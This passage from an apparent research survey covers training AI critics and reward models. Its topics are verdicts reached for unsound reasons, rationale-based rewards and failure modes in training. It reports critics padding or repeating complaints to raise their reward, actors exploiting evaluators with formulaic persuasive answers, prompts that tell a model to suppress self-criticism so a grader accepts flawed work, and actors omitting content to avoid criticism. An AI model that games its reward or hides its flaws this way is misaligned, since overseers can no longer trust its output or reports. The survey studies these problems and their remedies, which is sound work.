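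Agreement reached through discussion is even weaker evidence. Chen's raters ended with unanimous labels for all 220 failures because they discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let one confident person persuade the others. The alphas from before the discussion, 0.72 and 0.64, are a better indication of how hard the task was.

Researchers can test accuracy directly if they know the right answer in advance. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older medical study in which researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it and asked journal editors to rate the reviews. The editors tended to rate reviews somewhat higher when they reported more of the flaws, so the ratings reflected at least part of what makes a review useful.

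## Right verdicts with unsound reasons, and human critiques as a reward

If people have already labeled which of two answers is better, a program can check a critic's verdict without a rater. Developers usually train generative reward models this way. The critic writes a critique and picks an answer, but the reward depends only on whether the pick matches the human label (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't).

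*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a critic reaching the right verdict for an unsound reason. A user writes that their presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A is sympathetic and offers some advice. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The critic correctly prefers A, but only because A has a bulleted list. Training would reward this critique as much as one that mentioned A's sympathy, so the critic could learn to look for bullet points.

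### Two options and lucky guesses

In mathematics, rewarding a model for the right answer also checks its reasoning fairly well, because there are so many possible wrong answers that bad reasoning is unlikely to produce the right one. The same reward is a weaker check on a critic that compares two answers, because the critic can be right half the time by guessing.

A hypothetical critic judges 100 pairs of answers and gets 75 right. It knows the better answer in some pairs and guesses in the rest, so all 25 errors are guesses. Guesses are right half the time, so about 25 of the right verdicts, or about a third, were lucky guesses. Under the same assumptions, the share of right verdicts that are lucky guesses for a critic with accuracy $a$ is about $(1-a)/a$.

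*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published in January 2026, measured how often right verdicts come with flawed critiques. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences and written comments. They counted a critique as flawed if its arguments had too little in common with the human ones. The third column of the table shows what pure guessing would predict from each critic's accuracy on HelpSteer3:

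| Critic | Right verdicts | Lucky share if all errors are guesses | Measured share with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1-7B, a small generative reward model | 65% | 54% | 44% |

The guessing model roughly predicts the number of flawed critiques, but not the exact number for each critic. The two larger critics have more than it predicts, perhaps because some bad reasons work better than chance. For example, if the longer answer usually wins, choosing B because it "is more detailed" will often give the right verdict. The small critic has fewer than predicted, which makes sense if many of its errors came from being misled rather than from guessing.

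On a set of 500 maths problems, the same models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Maths datasets do have this problem when they include multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and developers usually drop those questions or rewrite them to ask for the answer itself. They can't rewrite a comparison of two answers this way.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers define a flaw. Lai and colleagues also used HelpSteer3, but used a model to check whether each critique gave the decisive reason from a reference critique. By this measure, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts had unsound reasons, less than half the rate in the table. The rate was 59% for RRM-32B, an open generative reward model. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 6%, but it had also written the reference critiques and judged the results. Stronger models and those that reason at length before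 answering generally had lower rates, so today's best critics probably do better than those in the table.

### Counting the human reasons a critic finds

In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed a finer measure, rationale consistency, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. GPT-5 split the human comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, keeping concrete problems and dropping vague remarks such as "Response 1 is better". Each pair has three to seven points, and the average is 4.4.

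The critic gives its verdict and its five most important reasons. Another model compares the reasons with the human points and scores each human point from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully matched). Each reason can match only one human point, so a critic can't write "A ignores the instructions" and get credit for three different violations.

If $S_k$ is the highest total score that such a matching can reach for pair $k$, and $h_k$ is the number of human points, then over $N$ pairs

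$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k}.$$

This is recall with partial credit.

In one example, a user asks for ads for something called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. Human experts preferred answer B and made four points:

- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit these ads.
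- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, so their verdicts alone don't distinguish them. o3 made three of the four points and scored 0.75. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that promises ads of under 100 characters, but it scored 0 because it didn't check how long A's ads were.

Across the whole collection, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

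Without a human score, it's hard to say how far below people the models are. A score of 0.4 seems poor, since five reasons are enough to cover all the points for most pairs, but a second person wouldn't score 1 either. In the study of *Nature* papers by Kim and colleagues, only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. People would probably agree more here, because comparing two short answers is a less open task than reviewing a paper.

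The measure is fairly stable. Two models did the matching and produced almost identical scores. Critics also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with comments from other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The measure therefore dependably captures agreement with human comments, but it doesn't show whether the critic's other reasons are wrong.

Wang and colleagues call a critic that is right for the wrong reasons "deceptively aligned". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Here it implies no such intent.

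### What verdict-only training does to critiques

Rewarding only the verdict can make critiques worse than they were before training. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with a reward for the verdict alone and one with a reward that also depended on the human points:

| Critic | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
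| Reward for the verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Both copies learned to pick the right answer about equally well during training, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would not have noticed a difference. On creative writing, which the human comments used in training didn't cover, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline and produced little improvement.

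The researchers also had a model label common flaws in each reason. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. That figure rose to 62% after verdict-only training, but was close to zero with the combined reward. According to the researchers, the critic stops checking evidence in verdict-only training because checking takes effort and hardly raises the reward. It apparently picks a winner first and then praises it.

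Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of two models. Verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its right verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, this share hardly changed, going from 46% to 45%.

A critic's unsound reasons can matter even when only its verdicts are used as reward. A critic that prefers bulleted lists, for example, will be right only as long as better answers tend to have them, and an actor in training can add bullet points to anything. Lai and colleagues trained the same actor with two critics, RRM-32B and an untrained Qwen3-14B. The critics were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons much more often. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The actor trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got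 much worse on tests of science, code and general ability. The two critics differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the unsound reasons caused the decline.

### Putting the reasons into the reward

RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, pays a bonus for a critique that resembles the human one. A model picks out the main arguments in both and calculates F1, which combines precision and recall. (The researchers first tried recall alone, but the critic learned to pile up complaints.) The reward is

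$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

Wang and colleagues instead multiply two scores. The first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second depends on how many human points the critic makes and how early in its list they appear. For each reason that matches a human point, the program calculates the share of matches among all the reasons up to there. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points. If there are four human points and a critic's first and third reasons match, the score is

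$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.42.$$

If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is only (1/4 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.16. A critic therefore scores higher by putting the important points first.

Adding a bonus and multiplying have quite different effects on lucky verdicts. Take four critiques of the same pair. One has the right verdict and sound reasons, two have the right verdict and unsound reasons, and one has the wrong verdict. In group-based training, the push on each critique is its reward minus the group's average. With a bonus of 0.5, and a score of 0.8 for the sound reasons and 0 for the unsound ones in the product, the pushes are as follows:

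| Critique | Verdict only | Bonus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | +0.25 | +0.625 | +0.6 |
| Right verdict, unsound reasons (each of two) | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.2 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.75 | −0.875 | −0.2 |

The bonus still makes lucky critiques more likely here, though less so than before, while the product makes them less likely but gives them the same reward as wrong verdicts. Lai and colleagues use a simpler version of the product in which the reasons either pass or fail, so the reward is 1 if both the verdict and the reasons are right and 0 otherwise.

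Rewarding the reasons also helps when all four verdicts are right. A verdict-only reward then scores all four critiques the same, so the critic learns nothing from the pair. If the reasons count, it can still learn which critique was best.

All these methods give good reasons no credit when the verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the critic's verdicts stopped following from its reasons. The RM-NLHF researchers tried rewarding good reasons even when the verdict was wrong, which lowered average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

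EnGRICH, the method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, also adds a bonus for right verdicts, but the bonus can take any value up to a maximum. It depends on the critique's F1 against a list of key points. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated points, this is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that matches two points, misses one and misstates one scores 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57. If it had left out the misstated point, it would have missed two and scored 4/6, or about 0.67. The score therefore penalizes misstating a point more than omitting it. That seems sensible, because inaccurate critiques did more harm than incomplete ones when Cen and colleagues trained a model on damaged critiques of video descriptions.

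EnGRICH also uses the list of key points when all the critic's verdicts on a pair are wrong, which makes every reward zero. It shows the critic which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one in the group, so the critic has something to learn from.

### Pairs without a human critique

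Most preference data consists only of labels. Of the 164,000 pairs used to train RM-NLHF, about 36,000 had human critiques. In an experiment where half the pairs had human critiques, giving the bonus on those pairs and a plain verdict reward on the others worked worse than ignoring the critiques.

RM-NLHF uses a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the pair and the critic's critique. MetaRM learns from pairs that have a human critique and then supplies the bonus for the rest. It has to keep learning alongside the critic, because the critic's way of writing changes during training. A version frozen at the start became less accurate as training went on.

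Lai and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro write the missing reference critiques. They give it the two answers and the human label, and instruct it to explain why the preferred answer is better or, if there are no important differences, how minor ones such as tone or formatting justify the label. This makes references cheap, but the model starts with the winner and looks for reasons, which is what the researchers want to train their critics not to do. Some references could therefore contain unsound reasons.

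Li and colleagues train a model to write the list of key points. It first learns from 12,000 pairs whose key points another model extracted from human critiques. On 48,000 further pairs with only a label, its list earns a reward if critiques with the right verdict score higher on it than critiques with the wrong one. This brings back part of the original problem, because a false key point that favours the winner could also help earn the reward. Continued training on the human critiques should limit this. With more human critiques and the same total number of pairs, a larger share of the lists had only correct points, as judged by GPT-5.5.

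Wang and colleagues don't extend their method to pairs without human comments. They doubt that models can replace people here yet, because even the best models recover only about 40% of the points people make.

### Gains for critics and actors

In each study, critics trained with a reward for reasons also chose the better answer more often than critics trained only on verdicts. These are average accuracies over the benchmarks in each study:

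| Study | Critic | Benchmarks | Verdict-only reward | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 3 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 7 | 67.4% | 70.3% |

(The RM-NLHF paper gives 64.8% for its own critic, but that average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.)

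Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so independent comparisons are useful. Li and colleagues ran two of the earlier methods on their own data. With Gemma3-12B, RM-NLHF reached 67.2% and the method of Wang and colleagues 66.6%, both slightly below verdict-only training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, all three methods were within half a point. Wang's method was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, a fifth of the data. Li and colleagues also had an interest in showing their own method was better. Still, the earlier gains may depend on the model, the data or careful tuning.

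EnGRICH's gains depend on training the model that writes the key points. When Li and colleagues stopped training that model after the human critiques, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.7%, below the 67.4% from verdict-only training. When they rewarded reasons only on pairs with human critiques, accuracy was also 67.4%. So the human critiques helped little on the pairs they were written for, and the benefit came from extending them to the other pairs.

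Better critics also seem to train better actors:

- Four models compared answers from actors trained with the two kinds of critic in RM-NLHF. On average, they preferred the actor whose critic had learned from human critiques in 52% of cases and the other actor in 39%. The preferred actor also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the result.
- In the study by Wang and colleagues, the actor's score for creative writing was 69 with the combined reward and 62 with the verdict-only reward. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21 and 19, with overlapping margins of error.
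- Lai and colleagues averaged eight benchmarks. An actor that started at 53.9 reached 57.6 with a verdict-only critic of the 8B size and 59.7 with one trained on reasons. With an untrained critic of the same size it reached 58.1, so verdict-only training had made the critic slightly less useful.
- In a test with automatic checks, an actor trained with EnGRICH's critic followed every instruction in 87.1% of the prompts. The figure was 84.8% before training and 83.7% with a verdict-only critic.

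The last result is especially useful because no model judged it. Models did at least some of the scoring in the other comparisons and could share the critics' preferences.

Lai and colleagues also asked which benchmark score best predicts how well a critic trains actors. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the actor's later performance, while the share of pairs on which the critic got both the verdict and the reasons right had a correlation of 0.95. These figures come from only a handful of critics, several of them versions of the same model. The critics' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much.

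### Can a model judge critiques by itself?

Human critiques would be unnecessary if a strong model could tell whether a critique is correct without one. The RM-NLHF researchers tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled correct or incorrect themselves. Three models judged the critiques in two ways. In one test, they saw only the conversation, the two answers and the critique. In the other, they compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique.

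| Model | Unaided | Compared with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 (49%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 (27%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |

All three did better with the human critique, and the gap for GPT-5 mini is too large to be due to chance. But we can conclude little else from 49 examples, because each critique changes a score by two percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 mini's 86% runs from about 73% to 93%. The researchers also compared several similarity measures, some of which differed by only one or two critiques, and chose their reward partly based on these results.

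The two tests also had different instructions. The unaided models were told to judge whether the critique was accurate. The instructions for the comparison were to look for decisive reasons and ignore minor points, so a true but trivial complaint should pass only the first test. GPT-4o mini's 27%, worse than guessing, could mean that most of the critiques were flawed and that it accepted nearly all of them. An unaided model told to look for the decisive reason might have done better.

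The human critiques may also have influenced the labels. The researchers had these critiques in front of them while labelling, and a critique that agrees with a human one is easy to accept.

Lai and colleagues ran a similar check on 53 right verdicts by Qwen3-14B. People and Gemini 3 Pro both judged whether the reasons agreed with the reference, and Gemini's judgments had an F1 of 0.90 against the human ones. This shows that a strong model can compare two critiques about as a person would, but the check didn't test whether the reference was right.

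### Valid points that no human made

A more basic objection to all these rewards is that a critic can be right about something the human didn't mention. This probably happens often. When scientists rated AI reviews of *Nature* papers, most of the criticisms that no human reviewer had raised were correct.

The effect of a valid new point on the score depends on the method. Under rationale consistency, it earns nothing but does no harm unless it takes up one of the critic's five places. In the reward built on rationale consistency, a valid new point at the top of the list pushes the matching reasons down and lowers the score. RM-NLHF can penalize new points more heavily. If the human critique has one main argument and the critic makes that argument and two other good ones, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is exactly 0.5. The critic just misses the bonus, which it would have earned by making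 only the human's argument. EnGRICH ignores anything outside its list, so new points don't affect the score.

A critic trained this way could learn to stay close to what people usually say. That would be especially bad if developers want critics to find faults that people overlook.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could penalise valid alternative reasons, but think this is rarely a problem. Their evidence is that strong models' reasons usually match the references. On HelpSteer3, 88% of GPT-5's right verdicts came with matching reasons when it was allowed to think first, even though another company's model had written up the references from the human comments. If most verdicts had many equally good reasons, we would expect less agreement.

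This is a reasonable answer for pairs in which one fault clearly decides the verdict. It doesn't help much with secondary points, because a critique passes the test if it names the decisive reason, even if it omits everything else. The models may also agree with one another on reasons that people would find less important. This is a risk on the two benchmarks where Gemini wrote the references from labels alone.

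### Checking whether the reasons support the verdict

In *Judging the Justification* (October 2026), Sun, Bai and colleagues do not use reference critiques. They argue that a valid critique can differ from a reference, and that one resembling a reference can still rely on false claims. Their method, DeCert, treats a critique as an argument for its verdict and gives that argument three scores between 0 and 1.

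The first score, soundness, measures whether the critique's claims are true and whether its conclusions follow from them. A model checks each claim against the two answers. A conclusion counts as no more reliable than the weakest claim it depends on.

The second, coverage, measures whether the critique addresses the important differences between the answers. GPT-4o mini reads the question and both answers, but not the critique, and lists up to six issues that should affect the choice. The critique gets credit for each issue it addresses with a sound claim, and more credit for the more important ones.

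The third, decision support, measures whether the critique has established enough to justify its verdict. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If a critique establishes that A wins on the first two and says nothing about the others, DeCert gives the others to B, the worst case for A. A's lead is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Rescaling this lead from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1 gives a score of (1 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. A critique that establishes only that A wins on correctness would score 0.40, because B could still win overall.

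The final score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ metres. Answer A correctly says about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about 5 minutes. Two critiques both prefer A:

| What the critique says about B's result | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Final score |
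|---|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from a wrong unit conversion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| It is "factually correct", but A is better presented | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

A reward based only on the verdict would score these critiques equally. Sun and colleagues use them as a training pair to teach the critic to prefer the first. They sample eight critiques for each question. When all eight verdicts are right, they pair the best critique with the worst if their scores are far enough apart. About 3,000 of their 8,000 pairs are of this kind.

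Qwen3-8B reached 76.2% accuracy on one benchmark when trained with DeCert, compared with 73.5% after verdict-only training on the same data. On another benchmark, which counts a verdict only if it stays right when the two answers swap places, it scored 52.0% compared with 48.3%. Gains for a Llama model were similar. DeCert's critiques also agreed better with the human points that Wang and colleagues had collected, although the training never used them. On a score that rewards matching points near the top of the list, agreement rose from 0.21 before training to 0.26 after it.

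DeCert still depends on a reference, because coverage compares each critique with GPT-4o mini's list of issues. On 500 pairs with human annotations, this list contained only 29% of the issues that people had found. GPT-4o, a larger model, listed 30%. The researchers argue that an issue can be valid even if people didn't mention it, so the list may be better than these figures suggest. But a critique gets no coverage credit for an issue that people found and the list omits, so the earlier objection to human references also applies to the model's list.

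Sun and colleagues also deliberately damaged 2,000 critiques to see whether the scores would drop. The final score dropped noticeably for 90% of the critiques with invented evidence and 92% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67% of those missing an important part of their argument. Omissions are the hardest of these faults for DeCert to detect, which fits the weakness of its issue lists. The score also dropped for about one in five critiques when the researchers had only added true but irrelevant details.

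In the most direct test of the critic's reasons, the researchers made a small edit to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, for example by removing an error, and asked the critic again. The Llama critic updated its assessment of the issue in 64.5% of cases before training with DeCert and in 88.9% after. The share of cases in which it repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 34% to 11%. A critic that updates its assessment after such edits is at least responding to the evidence it cites. It could still have reached its verdict for some other reason, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that the written reasons show how it did so.

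## How critics fail as a training signal

A critic that does well before training can fail during it, because the actor's work changes as it learns and because both models can learn tricks that raise their scores.

### More false alarms as the actor improves

As an actor improves, a larger share of a critic's flags fall on right answers, even if the critic gets no worse. Suppose a critic flags 80% of the actor's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Early in training, 10 of every 100 answers are wrong. The critic flags 8 of these and 18 of the 90 right answers, so 31% of its flags are correct. Later, only 2 of every 100 answers are wrong. The critic then flags an average of 1.6 wrong answers and 19.6 right ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

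If $d$ is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags and $f$ the share of right ones, then

$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers}} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

In the example, $d/f$ is 4. To keep half of its flags correct when 2% of answers are wrong, the critic would need a ratio of 49. If it still caught 80% of the wrong answers, it could flag only 1.6% of the right ones.

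False alarms are especially harmful in group-based training when all the answers in a group are right. Suppose the critic flags one of five right answers, so the scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.8, so the flagged answer gets a push of −0.8 and the others get +0.2. An accurate critic would have scored all five the same, and none would have got a push. As the actor improves, more groups contain only right answers, and in those groups the critic's mistakes are the only training signal. Random mistakes roughly cancel out over many groups. But if the critic tends to flag short proofs, for instance, the actor will learn to write longer ones.

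Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, the obvious remedy, can make it too lenient. When 2 in 100 answers are wrong, a critic that approves everything is right 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the critic in the example.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a small model to solve maths problems and criticise each of its own steps. About 29% of the answers in their sample were wrong, so approving everything would not have paid so well. Adding a reward for the right verdict on the final answer had these effects, averaged over five benchmarks:

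| Training reward | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 21.2% | 4.3% |
| Answer, format and verdict | 42.6% | 10.2% |

The critic caught twice as many wrong answers, but its ratio $d/f$ fell from 4.9 to 4.2, so each flag became slightly less reliable at any given error rate. The researchers also tried using the step-by-step critiques as a reward for the reasoning, but found no robust gain.

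Another remedy is to check each complaint before it affects the actor. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads a biography and names a fact that is probably false, or reads a program and proposes a test that it will probably fail. An external tool then checks the complaint. If the fault is real, the critic scores 1 and the actor 0. Otherwise, the actor scores 1 and the critic 0, so a false alarm no longer hurts the actor. (If the critic misses a real error, though, the actor gets rewarded for it.)

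With Qwen3-8B as the actor, the share of true facts in eight-sentence biographies fell from 65.3% to 64.1% early in training, because the critic was still reporting minor or nonexistent errors. The share later rose to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks.

The remedy depends on the tool's results. When the researchers replaced them with random labels, training slightly lowered a smaller actor's share of true facts, from 61.9% to 60.7%. Less extreme errors may do less harm, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards.

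### Critics that exploit their own reward

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) first rewarded its critic for recall alone. This reward did not penalize extra complaints, so the critic wrote more and more of them, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to F1, which worked for a while, but with longer training the critic began to repeat the same complaints. Its responses became extremely long, and its verdicts got worse while its reward for giving good reasons rose.

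A critic can raise its score by repeating itself if the scoring model counts each copy as a separate match. Suppose the human critique has two points, and the critic makes one of them along with three irrelevant points. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.33. If the critic repeats its one good point five more times, six of its nine points match. Precision rises to 2/3 and recall stays at 1/2, so F1 rises to 0.57, which is enough for RM-NLHF's bonus. The researchers now instruct the scoring model to look for repeated arguments first, but they don't report how well this works.

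A model that criticises its own work can raise its reward by leaving out the criticism. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies this with a word game. The model has to connect two words, such as "deep" and "nowhere", through a chain in which neighbouring words form common phrases, and list reasons why each phrase might be invalid. If it answers "deep", "down", "nowhere" and admits that "down nowhere" isn't a standard phrase, a grader will probably reject the link, but may accept the bad chain if the model declares every link valid.

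In their main experiment, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions to increase its score. The new instructions often included explicit directions to avoid or neutralise self-criticism. After the researchers had a language model delete these passages, the first model's reward fell, but it hid its flaws less often and did better by the standard the researchers actually cared about.

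This remedy works only if someone has noticed the trick. The researchers told the model that deleted instructions which behaviour to remove, and in most runs they had asked the model that wrote the instructions to look for such tricks. Ordinary training also leaves no instructions to edit, because it changes the model's weights. A simpler safeguard would be to hide the self-critique from the grader who scores the chain and grade the two separately, which is roughly how the researchers measured true quality.

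A model that both solves problems and criticises its solutions could also earn the critic's reward by giving answers that are easy to judge, such as obviously wrong ones. *Stepwise Think-Critique* removes the direct incentive to do this by applying the reward for the verdict only to the words of the critiques.

### Actors that exploit the critic

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths without using the correct answers. The evaluator, in this case the current version of the same model, read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". This evaluator writes no critique, but an actor can exploit a critic's verdict in the same way as it can exploit this reward.

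At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the correct answers. When the researchers continued training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The actor's solutions became formulaic, with the answer presented as the only logical conclusion or repeated many times. The evaluator apparently tended to agree, and the actor had learned to exploit this.

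Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers averaged rewards from the model itself and three others, because most of the evaluators rewarded the same empty phrases. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but someone needs correct answers to know when to stop.

Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%.

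The logarithm may help explain why so few are enough. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on 99 problems. This adds about 0.04 to the reward for each, or 4 in total. On the one remaining problem, the evaluator can detect that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.9. This loss outweighs all the gains. 1% might not be enough if the reward were 0 or 1. The experiment also used a small model and easy problems, so the percentage could be quite different with a larger model or harder problems.

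An actor can also avoid criticism by saying less. In one of the experiments in *RLAC*, the researchers compared a critic that learned along with the actor with one that stayed fixed. These are the average numbers of facts in a biography by the smaller actor, Qwen3-4B:

| Critic | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
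| Updated | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The actor with the fixed critic produced a slightly higher share of true facts, but it reached that share partly by leaving out true facts, while the actor with the updated critic added some. Some readers might still prefer the shorter biographies, which contain one fewer false fact.

*RLAC* also looked for a common sign of reward hacking, where the actor's writing moves further from the original model's without getting better. This happened with a fixed reward model but not with the updated critic, where accuracy rose along with the distance. However, the same tool checked the facts during training and in the final test, so an actor that had learned to exploit the tool's mistakes would have passed.

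### Critics that go out of date

The fixed critic in *RLAC* also became worse at finding errors. By the end of training, about 81% of the facts it flagged were true. Since 82.5% of all the facts in the test biographies were true, the critic did hardly better than picking facts at random. About 60% of the facts flagged by the updated critic were true, so it still found real errors about twice as often as random picking.

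The results for programming were similar. The share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, and its later tests were mostly minor variations of earlier ones. The updated critic stayed above 39%, even though its actor improved more. But the benefit to the actor was small. The actor with the updated critic solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in a standard benchmark, two more problems than the actor with the fixed critic, which solved 92.1%.

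Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied the same problem in agents. In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and a reward model scores the attempt. The critic writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each. The critic's reward depends on how much the score improves, and both models keep learning. The researchers compared ECHO with a version whose critic stayed fixed and with training without a critic:

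| Agent and critic | Shopping | Household tasks | Science experiments | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, updated critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, updated critic | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

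Updating the critic helped in every case. On the science tasks, agents did much worse with a fixed critic than with no critic, perhaps because they followed advice that no longer fitted their mistakes.

But the fixed critic seems to have had no training on these tasks, so it may have been bad from the start instead of going out of date. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the agents' failures early, midway and late in training. The typical failures changed most in the shopping and search tasks. In the science tasks, where the fixed critic did the most damage, early and late failures overlapped more. If going out of date were the whole explanation, we would expect the most damage where the failures changed most. Freezing a trained critic halfway through would be a better test.

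The results for shopping fit the researchers' explanation better. There the fixed critic looked strong early on, and the agent's progress slowed only later.

As an agent improves, critiques also have less left to improve. ECHO therefore gives more credit for gains near the top of the scale. If the score is $s_0$ before the critique and $s_1$ after it, with a maximum of 1, the critic's reward is

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}.$$

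Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. When the researchers used the plain difference between the scores instead, the smaller agent's results fell by 3.3 points on shopping and 4.3 on science.

Evaluators don't always need updating. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between an evaluator that changed with the actor and one that stayed fixed. This may be because their evaluator only had to classify answers as correct or incorrect, which is the same task throughout training. A critic that has to explain an agent's mistakes has new ones to explain as the agent learns.

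### Actors that give up right answers

Criticism can make an actor abandon a right answer. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models answered science questions, received comments that gave no new information, and answered again. On biology questions, Qwen3-max, a large model, went from wrong to right on 4.7% of the questions and from right to wrong on 7.0%, which was about one in seven of the questions it had first answered correctly.

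This makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose the actor in the first example always gives up the same share of the right answers that the critic flags. If 10 in 100 answers are wrong early in training, the actor spoils about 2.5 right answers and can repair up to 8 wrong ones, so the critic can help. If only 2 in 100 are wrong later, the critic flags 19.6 right answers and the actor spoils about 2.7 of them. It can repair at most 1.6 wrong ones, so revision makes the answers worse on balance.

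A reward for the final answer alone treats an actor that gave up a right answer like one that never knew it. *ReCrit* instead distinguishes four outcomes:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

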